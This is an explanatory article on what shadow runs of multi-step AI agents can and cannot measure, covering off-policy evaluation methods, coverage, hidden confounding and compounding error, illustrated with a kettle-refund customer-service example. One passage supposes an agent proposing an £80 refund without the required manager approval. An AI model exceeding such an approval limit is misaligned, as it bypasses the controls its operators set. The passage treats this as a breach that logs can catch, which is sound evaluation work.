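# What shadow evaluation of multi-step AI agents cannot observe

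## What does a shadow run of an AI agent record, and what can it never record?

A shadow run tests an AI system on real work before anyone lets it do that work. A company sends the system its live cases and records what it would do with each, while human workers go on handling them. None of the system's proposals reaches a customer or changes a company record. Hospitals use the same method and call it a "silent trial". *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) defines this as building an AI system into the hospital's working systems without affecting patient care.

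Medical systems in silent trials typically make one prediction per case, such as whether a chest X-ray shows an abnormality. An AI agent, by contrast, is a language model (a program that produces text) that uses software tools to carry out a task over several steps. For example, it might read a customer's message, look up the order, write back, wait for an answer, and then pay out a refund. The right action at each step depends on the result of the previous one. In a shadow run, the agent's actions never take effect, so no step produces a result.

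These terms are not used consistently. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automated workflows on the code-hosting site, calls a workflow "staged" if it only previews its changes, and reserves "shadow evaluation" for one that makes real changes to a stand-in target. The shadow run described here corresponds to GitHub's staged mode.

### A damaged kettle

A customer writes to a shop that a new kettle arrived with a cracked base. A human worker reads the message, checks the order and sends a replacement. The agent, running in shadow, receives the same message and order record, and proposes asking the customer for a photo. It handles such complaints by waiting for the photo and refunding the money if the photo shows the damage.

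The *state* of the case is everything about it at a given step that affects what happens next, including the messages so far, the order record, the stock of kettles, and the customer's patience, which no system records. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a worker or an agent chooses an action in each state. The workers' policy is the *behaviour policy* because it produced the recorded case. The agent's policy is the *target policy*, whose live results the shop wants to know. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions from the opening message to the outcome.

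Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on extended conversations with language models, give the link between one step and the next. In slightly different letters from theirs, it is

s₍t+1₎ ~ P( · | s₍t₎, a₍t₎ )

The next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action just taken. A shadow run samples the next state only after the human worker's actions.

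| Point in the case | With the human worker (happened) | With the agent (did not happen) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Customer reports a cracked kettle | The same message |
| First action | Worker sends a replacement | Agent proposes asking for a photo, and the log records the proposal |
| Customer's reply | "Thanks, when will it come?" | Unknown: a photo, a complaint or silence |
| Second action | Worker gives a delivery date | A refund if a photo arrives, but no photo arrived |
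| Outcome | Replacement arrives; the shop has paid for a kettle and postage | Unknown |

The log does not include even the refund. Anyone who says that the agent "would have refunded" is either assuming a photo that the customer never took or relying on a plan that the agent happened to write in advance.

*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) formally defines a shadow run for a controller that decides how much conversation history, prompt detail and tool use to allow at each turn. At every turn, the system executes the existing policy's action and only logs the shadow action. The run is passive if setting the shadow action to any other value would not change the probability of the executed action. Passivity makes the run safe but leaves most of the table's last column blank. *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, likewise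 argues that a run that does not affect the user's experience cannot measure it.

### Three gaps

Let Y be the result the shop cares about, say the total cost of the case. Statisticians write Y(a) for the value that Y would take if somebody took action a. Y(replacement) is in the shop's accounts. Y(photo) is a *counterfactual outcome*, the result the case would have had under a different action. The effect of switching from one to the other is

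Y(photo) − Y(replacement)

and the shadow run supplies only the second term. No test of any kind can show both terms for the same case. A live trial gets round this by treating some customers one way and some the other, then comparing averages, whereas in a shadow run every customer gets the human treatment.

When a task has several steps, Y(photo) has no definite meaning until we specify who acts next. If the agent issues a refund after the photo request, the cost will probably differ from what it would be if a worker took over and sent a kettle. The shop wants to know Y under the agent's whole policy, from the first message to the last.

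The log lacks three things needed to calculate that number. The first is the action's effect on the shop's own systems. A refund might move money and close an order, or the payment system might reject it because the customer paid with a gift card. The second is the customer's reply, which might be a clear photo, a blurred one, or an angry message about having to prove the damage. The third is the later path, meaning all the states the case would have passed through after that, with the agent choosing a new action in each. A working copy of the shop's software might supply the effect on systems. Getting the reply requires a customer or a stand-in for one, and producing the later path requires using both the software copy and the customer or stand-in repeatedly.

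These gaps appear only once the agent proposes something different from what the worker did. If the agent had also chosen to send a replacement, with a similar message, the recorded reply would be a fair guide to the reply it would have received. But an agent that never differed from the workers would offer little beyond speed and price. If some workers do ask for photos, their cases provide evidence about what happens next, and off-policy evaluation is an attempt to use that evidence.

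### The human's history, or the agent's own

After the first action, the tester has to decide what the agent sees next.

Shadow runs usually put the agent back on the human worker's history. The agent then reads that a replacement is on its way and that the customer wants to know when it will arrive. It proposes giving a delivery date, as the worker did, and the log records agreement. But under its own policy, the agent would have been waiting for a photo, perhaps from a customer who was losing patience. The test never makes the agent deal with a situation that its own actions created.

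The alternative is to let the agent continue from its own first action. It has asked for a photo, but the next recorded message is "Thanks, when will it come?", which answers a message the agent did not send. Tool results also stop matching the agent's actions. The stock system shows a kettle leaving the warehouse, though the agent never ordered one. The tester can make up tool results that fit, but the run is then a simulation, not a record of the case.

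Another post on the same blog, tianpan.co's *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation*, describes this dilemma from practice, and test designers have had to choose how to handle it. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, supplies the full recorded history and scores only the last reply, because once a model's answer departs from the transcript, the recorded follow-ups may no longer make sense. Giving every model the same starting point makes the ranking fair but is of little use for learning how each model would have changed the conversation. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing programs that pick which model answers each message, uses recorded conversations but also adds a separate track with simulated users, because a request for clarification can lead to different later turns than an immediate answer.

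In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the borrowed material matters, using a language model to play the users. They looked for scenarios in which two models got opposite verdicts when each held its own conversation, then tested one of the models on material recorded from the other.

| Material given to the tested model | Fail became pass (recorded model had passed) | Pass became fail (recorded model had failed) | Verdict changed when the recording was the tested model's own |
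|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded user messages only | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| The whole recorded history, with only the last reply left to the tested model | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

Supplying only the recorded user messages corresponds to letting an agent continue on its own, and supplying the whole history corresponds to putting it back on the human's path. In both setups, about half or more of the verdicts switched to match those of the model that made the recording. The rate over all cases would probably be lower, because Chen and colleagues chose pairs with opposite verdicts. Overall pass rates also stayed close on a matched set of 200 tests: 36.5% in live conversation, 35.0% with frozen user messages (from the same model or another) and 32.5% with a supplied history. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in a total, so a log might give a roughly correct average even if it is wrong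 about many individual cases.

*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It compared scripted with live simulated conversations for AI interpreters and found significant differences in only 4 of 12 comparisons, all favouring the live version. It concludes that testers can learn nearly as much from a fixed script, and far more cheaply. That is plausible for an interpreter, whose job is to pass on what other people say, but the finding probably does not apply to an agent that steers the conversation by asking for photos and offering refunds.

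### When the true answer arrives anyway

These limits mostly don't apply to a spam filter. In a shadow run, the filter labels each incoming message, and the recipient later marks the message as junk or answers it. The filter's label doesn't change whether the message is spam, so a tester who knows the true label can score any label the filter might have given. The task has only one step, so there are no later steps for the shadow run to miss.

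Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) make the same distinction in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. When the data include the correct answer, one can compute the loss for every possible prediction. An interactive system's logs, however, contain feedback only on the predictions the system showed. The logs are therefore incomplete, and they are also biased toward the predictions the old system chose most often.

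Software that reads chest X-rays can be checked in the same way as a spam filter, because whether a lung contains a tumour does not depend on the software's output. In a British evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the software ran with its outputs hidden from radiologists and clinicians, and reviewers examined them afterwards. The kettle case has no such independent answer. One worker sent a replacement, but that does not make asking for a photo wrong. A supervisor could grade the request as sensible, but that would be an opinion about what would have followed.

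Even a spam filter affects the labels used to evaluate it. Once it goes live, it hides messages, and recipients stop marking the ones they no longer see. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* recommends letting a small sample of messages through unfiltered. A sample of 0.1% or even 0.001% of traffic can be enough to measure performance, because ten thousand examples give quite an accurate estimate.

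### What a shadow run does show

A shadow run covers the cases the shop actually gets, including messages with no order number and messages with three complaints at once. Running on real cases can reveal a large drop in performance. In *The silent trial* (2022), the AUC of a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when the model was run on new patients in real time. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all shifted. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for putting such models into medical records systems, adds that silent runs check whether the data connections work and can expose a model whose developers selected patients using information not yet available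 at the time of prediction.

An agent's log also shows malformed tool calls, such as a refund instruction without an order number, which is faulty whether or not anyone carries it out. It shows some rule breaches too. If the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds over £50 and the agent proposes £80 without it, the proposal breaks the rule whatever the customer would have replied. Wang's shadow logs showed no breach of the monitored limits, but they did show that the controller fell back on default behaviour in some environments. However, the log can reveal breaches only in states that the agent was shown. If the kettle agent tends to pay out on blurred photos, a run in which no photo arrives will not expose this tendency.

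The shop also learns how long the agent took to produce each proposal and how much the computing for it cost. The cost of a whole case remains unknown, because the photo request would have added an exchange of messages that the human's case did not contain.

### Claims about workflow and savings

Some published guidance overstates what a shadow run can measure. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends shadow deployments for high-risk uses and holds that they allow a company to assess accuracy, safety and "impact on workflow" without risk to patients. But measuring impact on workflow requires comparing how staff work with the output and without it, and during a shadow run they work only without it. McCradden and colleagues write of "testing workflow integration", which is a more limited goal. A shadow run can largely settle whether the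 output arrives in the right place, on time and in a form that staff could use.

Zhou's argument relies on an analogy with shadow-mode validation of other AI systems, but the evidence from those systems gives it little support. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials, which overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUC and precision. Far fewer checked outputs against the clinical truth on site, and the review found relatively little about how people interacted with the system. *AI as an intervention* claims, more defensibly, that a silent trial can measure an outcome that correlates with the one of interest. The usefulness of that measurement depends on the correlation, which may not hold once staff start acting on the output.

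Wang concludes, contrary to Zhou, that the shadow logs from the controller's own trial cannot be used to estimate realised savings. The logs did not record actual token use (tokens are the units of text by which providers charge), and the controller's recommendations never took effect. Adding token counts would show how many tokens the existing policy used, which is the Y(replacement) of the kettle case, but the other term, token use under the controller's recommendations, would still be missing. To measure savings, Wang had to let the controller act in a separate experiment of 300 turns spread over five strategies. There it used 581.1 tokens per turn, 17.4% fewer than the 703.8 used by a cautious fixed rule.

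## Can the agent's live results be estimated from the human workers' records?

Off-policy evaluation uses cases recorded under one policy to estimate how well another, the target policy, would do. For the shop, that means finding past cases in which workers happened to do what the agent would have done, and using those results to estimate how the agent would have done in the cases where workers did something else. The method works well for a single decision that workers make in varied ways. Over twenty decisions in a row, it usually runs out of suitable cases, and several features of human work can undermine it sooner.

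### One decision

Suppose for now that the agent makes one choice per case and that the shop later learns whether the case ended well. The shop has records of 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones. In 90% of the easy cases, workers took the action the agent would have taken, and 95% of those cases ended well. In the hard cases, workers took the agent's action only 10% of the time, and 50% of those cases ended well.

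| | Cases | Worker took the agent's action | Successes among those | Weight per record | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 720 | 684 | 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 | 760 |
| Hard | 200 | 20 | 10 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 694 | | 860 |

Averaging the 740 cases in which human and agent agreed gives a success rate of 694/740, or 93.8%, which is too high. Hard cases are a fifth of the shop's work but only 20 of those 740 records, because workers usually chose a different action from the agent's when a case was hard. *Inverse propensity weighting* corrects for this by dividing each matching record's result by the probability that a worker would take that action in such a case. Each matching hard record counts ten times, because workers took the agent's action in only one hard case in ten. The weighted successes total 860 out of 1,000, or 86%, which is what the agent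 would achieve live (95% of 800 easy cases plus 50% of 200 hard ones).

If the agent's choices are partly random, the weight becomes the agent's probability of the action divided by the workers' probability of it. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Recommendation Systems*, a practitioner's explainer, gives the example of an old recommender that shows a phone with probability 0.4 and a new one that shows it with probability 0.6. Each recorded purchase of the phone counts 1.5 times. If the probabilities were 0.001 and 0.1, a single click would count 100 times, and the estimate would depend heavily on whether it happened.

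The shop's table has a milder form of the same weakness. Two extra successes among the 20 hard records would raise the estimate by two percentage points, while two extra among the 720 easy ones would raise it by about 0.2 points. Analysts often cap the weights, or divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. Both methods reduce the noise but add some bias.

### Many decisions

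For a task with several steps, the shop has to compare whole trajectories. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's probability of each action and the probability of each next state. The next-state probabilities are the same for the workers and the agent, because they describe how customers and company systems respond to a given action in a given state. They cancel when we divide the trajectory's probability under the agent by its probability under the workers, so the shop doesn't need a model of its customers.

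Write π for the agent's policy, b for the workers' policy and Y for the result of a case with n steps. The ratio at step t is

ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

and the *importance sampling* formula gives the agent's average live result as

V(π) = average over the workers' cases of ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ × Y

In the cracked kettle example, suppose 20% of workers ask for a photo, and of those who receive a clear one, half issue a refund and half send a new kettle. The agent always asks for a photo and then issues a refund. A record with a photo request followed by a refund gets a weight of 1/0.2 × 1/0.5 = 10. A record in which the worker sent a replacement straight away gets a weight of zero, because the agent would never have produced it.

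*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) also gives a less noisy version for tasks in which costs or gains arrive along the way. This version multiplies each cost or gain only by the ratios up to the step where it arose, since later choices could not have affected it. This doesn't help if the shop cares about an outcome it learns only at the end, such as whether the customer bought again.

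The formula is correct only if workers sometimes take each action the agent might take, in each state the agent might reach. This condition is called *coverage*. Formally, b(a | s) must be above zero wherever π(a | s) is.

### How fast the usable records run out

If the agent is deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choice in the same state, every record in which the worker chose differently even once gets a weight of zero. If workers match the agent with the same probability at each step, the share of records that have a nonzero weight is that probability raised to the power of the number of steps.

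| Workers match the agent at | Records left after 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of steps | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 90% of steps | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 70% of steps | 17% | 0.08% | 0.000002% |

A company with 10,000 records of 20-step cases could use about 1,200 of them if the agent matched the human worker 90% of the time at each step, and about eight if it matched 70% of the time.

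In practice, match rates vary between cases, so the share of records that match the agent throughout overstates how well those records represent all the cases. Suppose workers match the agent at 99% of steps in half the cases and at 81% in the other half, so that the average is still 90%. About 42% of records then match the agent at all 20 steps, but 98% of those come from the first half. Each one from the second half has to represent about 68 cases.

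The same thing happens with real experts in hospital records. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received exactly the treatments that a computer-learned policy recommended. Even for a policy that always chose the physicians' most common action in each state, the average was only 167. Shorter records have fewer chances to diverge from a policy, so the patients who matched the learned policy had stays averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals, against 13 in the data as a whole.

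One of their estimators ranked a policy of never treating anyone above every other policy, including the physicians' own. The only records that match this policy are those of patients who received neither fluids nor drugs, and doctors had left those patients untreated because they were less ill. Weighting could in principle correct for this difference, as it did in the shop's table, but only if doctors had also left some very sick patients untreated.

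Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named the general problem in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. The horizon is the number of steps in a task, and the curse is that the variance of a product of ratios can grow exponentially with it. Jiang and Li proved that part of this difficulty is unavoidable for any unbiased estimator that makes no further assumptions, in tasks where the state is the full history so far, as it is in a conversation. The estimator's variance is at least a sum of terms, one per step, each multiplying the uncertainty that arises at that step by the squared weight accumulated before it. With a deterministic agent and a 90% match rate, the average squared weight after 50 steps is 194, so the shop would need about 194 recorded cases to average out the chance in the final outcome as well as one live case would.

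### Getting more out of the same records

An estimator can escape that limit by assuming more, and the usual first step is to add a predictive model. The shop fits a model that predicts the result of each action in each kind of case, uses it to predict how the agent would do, and then corrects the prediction with the weighted errors that the model makes on matching records. For one decision, with q̂ as the model's prediction and r as the recorded result, each case contributes

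q̂(s, agent's action) + ρ × (r − q̂(s, worker's action))

This is called the *doubly robust* estimator because it gives the right answer on average in large samples if either the model or the probabilities are right.

Suppose the shop's model predicts 95% success in easy cases, which is correct, and 60% in hard ones, which is too high. On its own, the model would forecast 88% success overall. But it predicted 12 successes in the 20 matching hard records, and there were only 10. Multiplying that shortfall of two by the weight of 10 gives 20, which lowers the forecast for 1,000 cases from 880 successes to 860, or 86%.

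The doubly robust estimate is also more stable than plain weighting. If by chance workers had taken the agent's action in 26 hard cases instead of 20, with 13 successes, plain weighting would give 89%, because each of the six extra records counts ten times. The doubly robust estimate, using the same flawed model, would be 85.4%.

Jiang and Li extended this to many steps by working backwards from the end of each case, treating what follows each step as that step's result. They tested a variant of the method on a task that resembles customer service, where a program emails a possible donor to charity and chooses among 12 actions at each of 22 steps. They had no true results for new policies, so they fitted a simulator to real records and treated it as the truth. The variant was more accurate than both importance sampling and a model alone. However, the simulated records came from a policy that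 picked its actions uniformly at random, which no shop's workers do, so every action had some coverage in every state.

When coverage is poor, the estimate depends mostly on the model, which can be badly wrong without any sign in the data. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, discounted by the length of stay. On that scale, saving every patient would be worth about 50 at the average length of stay, but a model fitted to the hospital's records estimated the value of its own recommended policy at about 70.

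A different approach gives up on matching whole paths. The *marginal* estimator of Liu, Tang and colleagues compares how often the two policies visit each state. If d(s) is the share of steps that a policy spends in state s, each recorded step gets the weight

d_π(s) / d_b(s) × π(a | s) / b(a | s)

so there are only two ratios, however long the task is. The shop cannot observe d_π, because the agent has never run, but the weights have to balance. The weighted number of arrivals in a state must equal the weight of that state itself, and Liu, Tang and colleagues search for weights that satisfy this condition using the workers' records alone.

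They illustrate the gain with states arranged in a circle. The behaviour policy mostly moves clockwise and the target policy mostly moves anticlockwise, with the same probability. Weights for whole paths can become enormous, because the two policies seldom follow the same route. But both policies visit every state equally often, so the ratio of their visit frequencies is always 1. If the probability is 0.7, no step gets a weight above about 2.3. In the shop, two workers might reach the same situation by different routes, such as having a clear photo on file and a kettle in stock. What happened next in one case is then evidence about the other.

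This relies on situations repeating, and conversations rarely repeat word for word. If the state is the full history, reaching it requires taking every earlier action in it, so d_π(s)/d_b(s) is the product of all the earlier ratios and the gain disappears. The shop can group histories into broader states, but the choice of grouping can change the answer. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the policies they learned agreed with the first policy on only 26% of treatment choices. Grouping can also discard information that influenced both the worker's decision and the result.

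### What the shadow log adds

Ordinary records do not contain the agent's choices, which the shop needs for the numerator of each ratio. The shop could run the agent on old cases, but the agent might then see information that has changed since, such as the stock of kettles. A shadow log records what the agent proposed at the time in every state the workers reached. If the agent is deterministic, these proposals supply every numerator. If its answers vary between runs, one proposal is not enough to show how likely each answer was, so the shop has to store the agent's probabilities or ask it several times.

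Before estimating anything, the shop can then count how many cases the agent and the workers would have handled identically from start to finish, and at which step the others diverge. Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the distribution of the weights, and for a deterministic agent this count is the most useful part of that distribution. If only 30 cases out of 10,000 match throughout, a precise-looking estimate for the whole task must depend mainly on a model.

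A shadow run usually returns the agent to the human's history at each step, so the log adds no new states. The agent's later proposals are useful if it would sometimes reach the same situations by another route. The shop's only evidence of what happens after a photo request is still the cases in which workers asked for photos, which it had before the shadow run. The log also doesn't provide the ratio's denominator, the probability that a worker would take a given action.

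### Probabilities that nobody wrote down

Some recommendation systems log the probability with which they showed each item, but a worker who sends a replacement logs only the replacement, so the shop has to estimate the probability of that choice from what workers did in similar cases. The result is sensitive to errors in this probability. If the shop believed that workers took the agent's action in 20% of hard cases when the true figure is 10%, each hard record would count five times instead of ten, and the final estimate would fall from 86% to 81%. These errors multiply across steps, so if every ratio is 10% too high, a 20-step record gets 6.7 times the weight it should.

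Much of the variety in human records may also come from differences between workers. If one worker always asks for photos and another never does, neither is choosing at random, but their records are still comparable if the queue assigns cases randomly. If the shop instead sends the angriest customers to its most experienced worker, the records are comparable only if the log shows which customers were angry.

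### What the worker knew and the log did not

Even exact counts are misleading if workers acted on information missing from the log. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) states the standard assumption, which in medicine means that the data include all the information clinicians use to choose treatments.

The shop's table shows what happens when this fails. Suppose workers can tell hard cases from easy ones, perhaps from a customer's voice on the phone, but the log doesn't record the difference. The shop sees that workers took the agent's action in 740 of 1,000 cases, so it divides each matching record by 0.74. The estimate is still 93.8%, the figure that weighting was supposed to correct. Fitting a model to the same records would also give 93.8%, so the doubly robust estimator wouldn't correct the error either.

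Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, consider the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both decisions and outcomes almost always false when nobody knows the policy that produced the records. Clinicians learn things from seeing and talking to patients that medical records typically do not code, and business decisions also depend on unlogged information. If this information can affect every decision, even a small influence on each one can bias the estimate by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If there is no limit on its influence, the records cannot determine how well the agent would perform.

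Their partial remedy is to assume a limit on how far hidden information could have shifted the decisions, then calculate the worst result for the new policy that would still fit the records. The resulting bounds were useful when hidden information affected only one decision. In their sepsis example, that decision is whether to give antibiotics on arrival, and they assume the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. Some customer service works like this, with an experienced person deciding how to treat a complaint and others following a script. A worker who stays with one customer throughout is a harder case, because what the worker senses early on can affect every later reply.

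It is easier to find out whether workers used information the agent didn't have in a shadow run than in most historical data. The shop knows exactly what the agent saw, because the agent sees only what the system sends it. While the cases are fresh, the shop can ask workers what else they took into account.

### When the action is a message

So far, "ask for a photo" has counted as one action. But a worker or an agent makes the request in writing, and two people rarely word it the same way. If the action is defined as the exact wording, almost no worker's record will match the agent's action.

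Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* by giving each query a fixed set of possible responses, such as the ones a language model produces most often. This lets them use feedback on an old model's responses to predict how often people would prefer a new model's first response. However, they study a one-step problem, and a shop cannot list every message its workers might write halfway through a complaint.

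In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how well the standard estimators handle text over many steps. They used four benchmarks for language-model agents, including one in which the agent shops on a website. They made weaker versions of each tested agent by replacing a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its actions with random ones, and ran every version to learn its true score. They then used each estimator to rank the versions from another agent's records alone, and compared that ranking with the true one by rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is perfect and −1 when it is completely reversed.

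| Estimator | Mean rank correlation with true scores |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.61 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Fitted model of future reward | +0.10 |
| Weighted importance sampling | +0.48 |

Importance sampling tended to rank a competent agent and a random one in the wrong order, though they should be easy to tell apart. The trajectory ratios spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Liu, Xiong and colleagues attribute some of the positive scores for weighted importance sampling to ties, which arose when the computer rounded tiny numbers to zero. Most of the tests ranked only five versions, so the individual figures are rough. The estimators that needed probabilities received the exact ones that the recording agent gave to its own text, an advantage no shop would have. A learned simulator of the environment did better, at +0.82.

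Sorting messages into a few types restores coverage. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) train a program to assign each text to one of a few codes that stand for broad strategies, and then evaluate the choice of code. This evaluation leaves out the *deployment gap*, which is the difference between how well the new system's texts and the old texts work within the same code. They prove that the new system's live value equals the value of its choice of codes plus this gap. For example, "Could you send me a quick photo so I can get a new one out today?" and "Photographic evidence is required" both request a photo, but they may get very different replies.

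Schweisthal and colleagues remove the gap by using the old system to write the texts. They draw drafts from it until one has the code that the new policy has chosen. In the shop, the old system is the human staff, so the estimate would describe workers who take the action the agent chose but use their own words. That may be useful, but it would not measure the effect of the agent's own wording.

### Actions that no worker takes

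Some of the agent's actions may never appear in the workers' records. For example, the shop's rules may forbid workers to issue a refund without a photo, or no worker may ever have replied at three in the morning. Strict procedures make these gaps more common, because when everyone follows a rule, the records don't show what happens otherwise. Gottesman and colleagues write that "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried," and *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that existing methods cannot evaluate new actions when the records contain no results for them.

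Suppose workers never took the agent's action in the 200 hard cases. The 720 matching easy records give 760 weighted successes. Dividing by all 1,000 cases gives 76%, which counts every hard case as a failure. Dividing by the total weight of 800 gives 95%, which is right only if the agent would succeed as often in hard cases as in easy ones. The true success rate could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, depending on how the agent would do in the hard cases.

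Using a million records instead of a thousand would narrow the error bars, but the two answers would still be 76% and 95%. More records help when workers rarely take an action, because the few matches accumulate, but not when workers never take it. Li, Bi and Ding (2026) make the same point about collecting more trajectories under the old policy in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*. They use the term "audit blind spots" for situations that the new policy visits often and the old one seldom or never visits, and propose a limited number of live trials aimed at these situations instead.

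This is a reason for the shop to start with modest changes. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to limit evaluation to policies that resemble the physicians' own and to actions with enough data. Off-policy evaluation is well suited to an agent that differs from the workers only in whether to ask for a photo, a question on which workers themselves disagree, but poorly suited to one that runs the whole case in its own way.

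### A health coach with seven users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied these methods to a real multi-step agent. Seven students talked with a health coach built on a language model, which could run code on their fitness data, search the web, and send emails. They rated 280 of its 350 turns from one to five stars. The records came from the coach itself, so the study compared different ways of running one system rather than an agent with human workers.

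Ozolcer and Bae reduced each reply to a choice of tool (none, search, code or email) and a choice of style (concise or detailed), rather than treating it as a unique text. This makes eight possible actions. The coach had not logged its probabilities, so they trained classifiers to estimate them. They multiplied the ratio for the tool by the ratio for the style and capped the product at 50. The cap affected at most 0.29% of these weights, which suggests that coverage of the eight actions was reasonable. However, the estimated tool probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.157, which Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge could bias the results.

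This reduction is easier to defend here than in the shop. The same language model would write the replies under every policy compared, so the texts within each type should change little. In the shop, an agent would replace a human writer, which would change the texts a great deal.

The study compared four rules for when to use tools. Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.524. Never using one scored 0.044, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.198. The intervals overlap considerably, and the ranking depends on how the score is calculated. Always using a tool came last on the unweighted objective score, which covers tool success and engagement, at 0.229 against 0.328 for never using one. It came first only when the score also included users' satisfaction and weighted the parts by how well each user understood health information.

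The average also hid large differences between users. For users with high health literacy but low confidence in their abilities, constant tool use raised the estimates of both objective results and satisfaction. For users with low literacy and high confidence, it lowered the estimates of objective results by 0.315 and satisfaction by 1.436 standard deviations. There were only seven people in four groups, so at least one group had no more than one member. These figures are therefore better treated as a reason to check subgroups than as findings about types of people.

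Ozolcer and Bae treat every turn as a separate one-step decision and "do not claim unbiased long-horizon policy value". Their weights correct for the choice made at the current turn but not for the earlier conversation, which the deployed coach produced. If a coach had used a tool from the first message on, the user would probably have been responding differently by the fifteenth. Late turns differed from early ones even under the deployed coach's single policy. Average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 from the fifteenth on, and tool use dropped from a peak of 70% to 26.3%.

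Estimating the long-run value would have required multiplying the ratios across whole conversations. The pilot had 23 sessions averaging about 15 turns each. Even if the coach had used a tool at its peak rate of 70% throughout, the expected number of 15-turn sessions with a tool at every turn would be 23 × 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.1.

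## Why can small errors grow once the agent acts on its own results?

An agent that handles a case alone has to work with whatever its earlier actions produced, including its mistakes. *Compounding error* means that failures grow over a task because an early mistake leads to states where further mistakes are more likely. In the simplest calculation, which leaves this effect out, the agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the case. The agent then completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 98% per step, that is 67% over 20 steps and 36% over 50.

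Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find how many steps a task can have before the success rate falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of 50%, the answer is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step and about 69 at 99%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. They assume that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself.

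Both assumptions can fail. If the customer with the cracked kettle has two orders on file and the agent picks the wrong one, its stock check, delivery date and refund will all concern the wrong kettle. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls it "history error accumulation" when later steps reuse an early wrong result as if it were correct. The final output can then be consistent and still wrong. But the customer might reply that she bought the blue kettle, and the agent might then find the right order. The formula counts that case as a failure, though the mistake added only one message.

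A shadow run that returns the agent to the worker's history tests neither possibility, because the worker has already chosen the right order by the next step.

### How much recovery matters

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 2% of steps while a case is on track. One version of the agent never recovers, while another has a 50% chance of getting back on track at each later step.

| | 20 steps | 50 steps |
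|---|---|---|
| Expected mistakes in the shadow log, either version | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Expected steps off track when live, no recovery | 3.7 | 18.8 |
| Expected steps off track when live, with recovery | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Chance of ending on track, no recovery | 67% | 36% |
| Chance of ending on track, with recovery | 96% | 96% |

The two agents' shadow logs would look the same. In live use, when the task is two and a half times as long, the agent that never recovers spends five times as many steps off track, while the off-track steps of the agent that can recover grow roughly in proportion to the task's length.

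### Bounds from imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert's recorded actions. The usual measure of success, like a shadow run, checks how often the program chooses the expert's action in states that the expert reached. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a program can do well on this measure and still perform worse than the expert by a margin that grows with the square of the number of steps in the task.

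Let T be the number of steps, ε the average rate of disagreement in the expert's states, and J the expected total cost of a case. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

J(agent) ≤ J(human) + T²ε

The chance of at least one disagreement in a case is at most Tε, the sum of the chances at each step. Until the first disagreement, the agent's case is identical to the human's. After it, the test gives no information about what the agent will do, so we have to assume the worst, a total cost of T. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε. The argument also assumes that customers and systems respond to an action in the same way whoever takes it.

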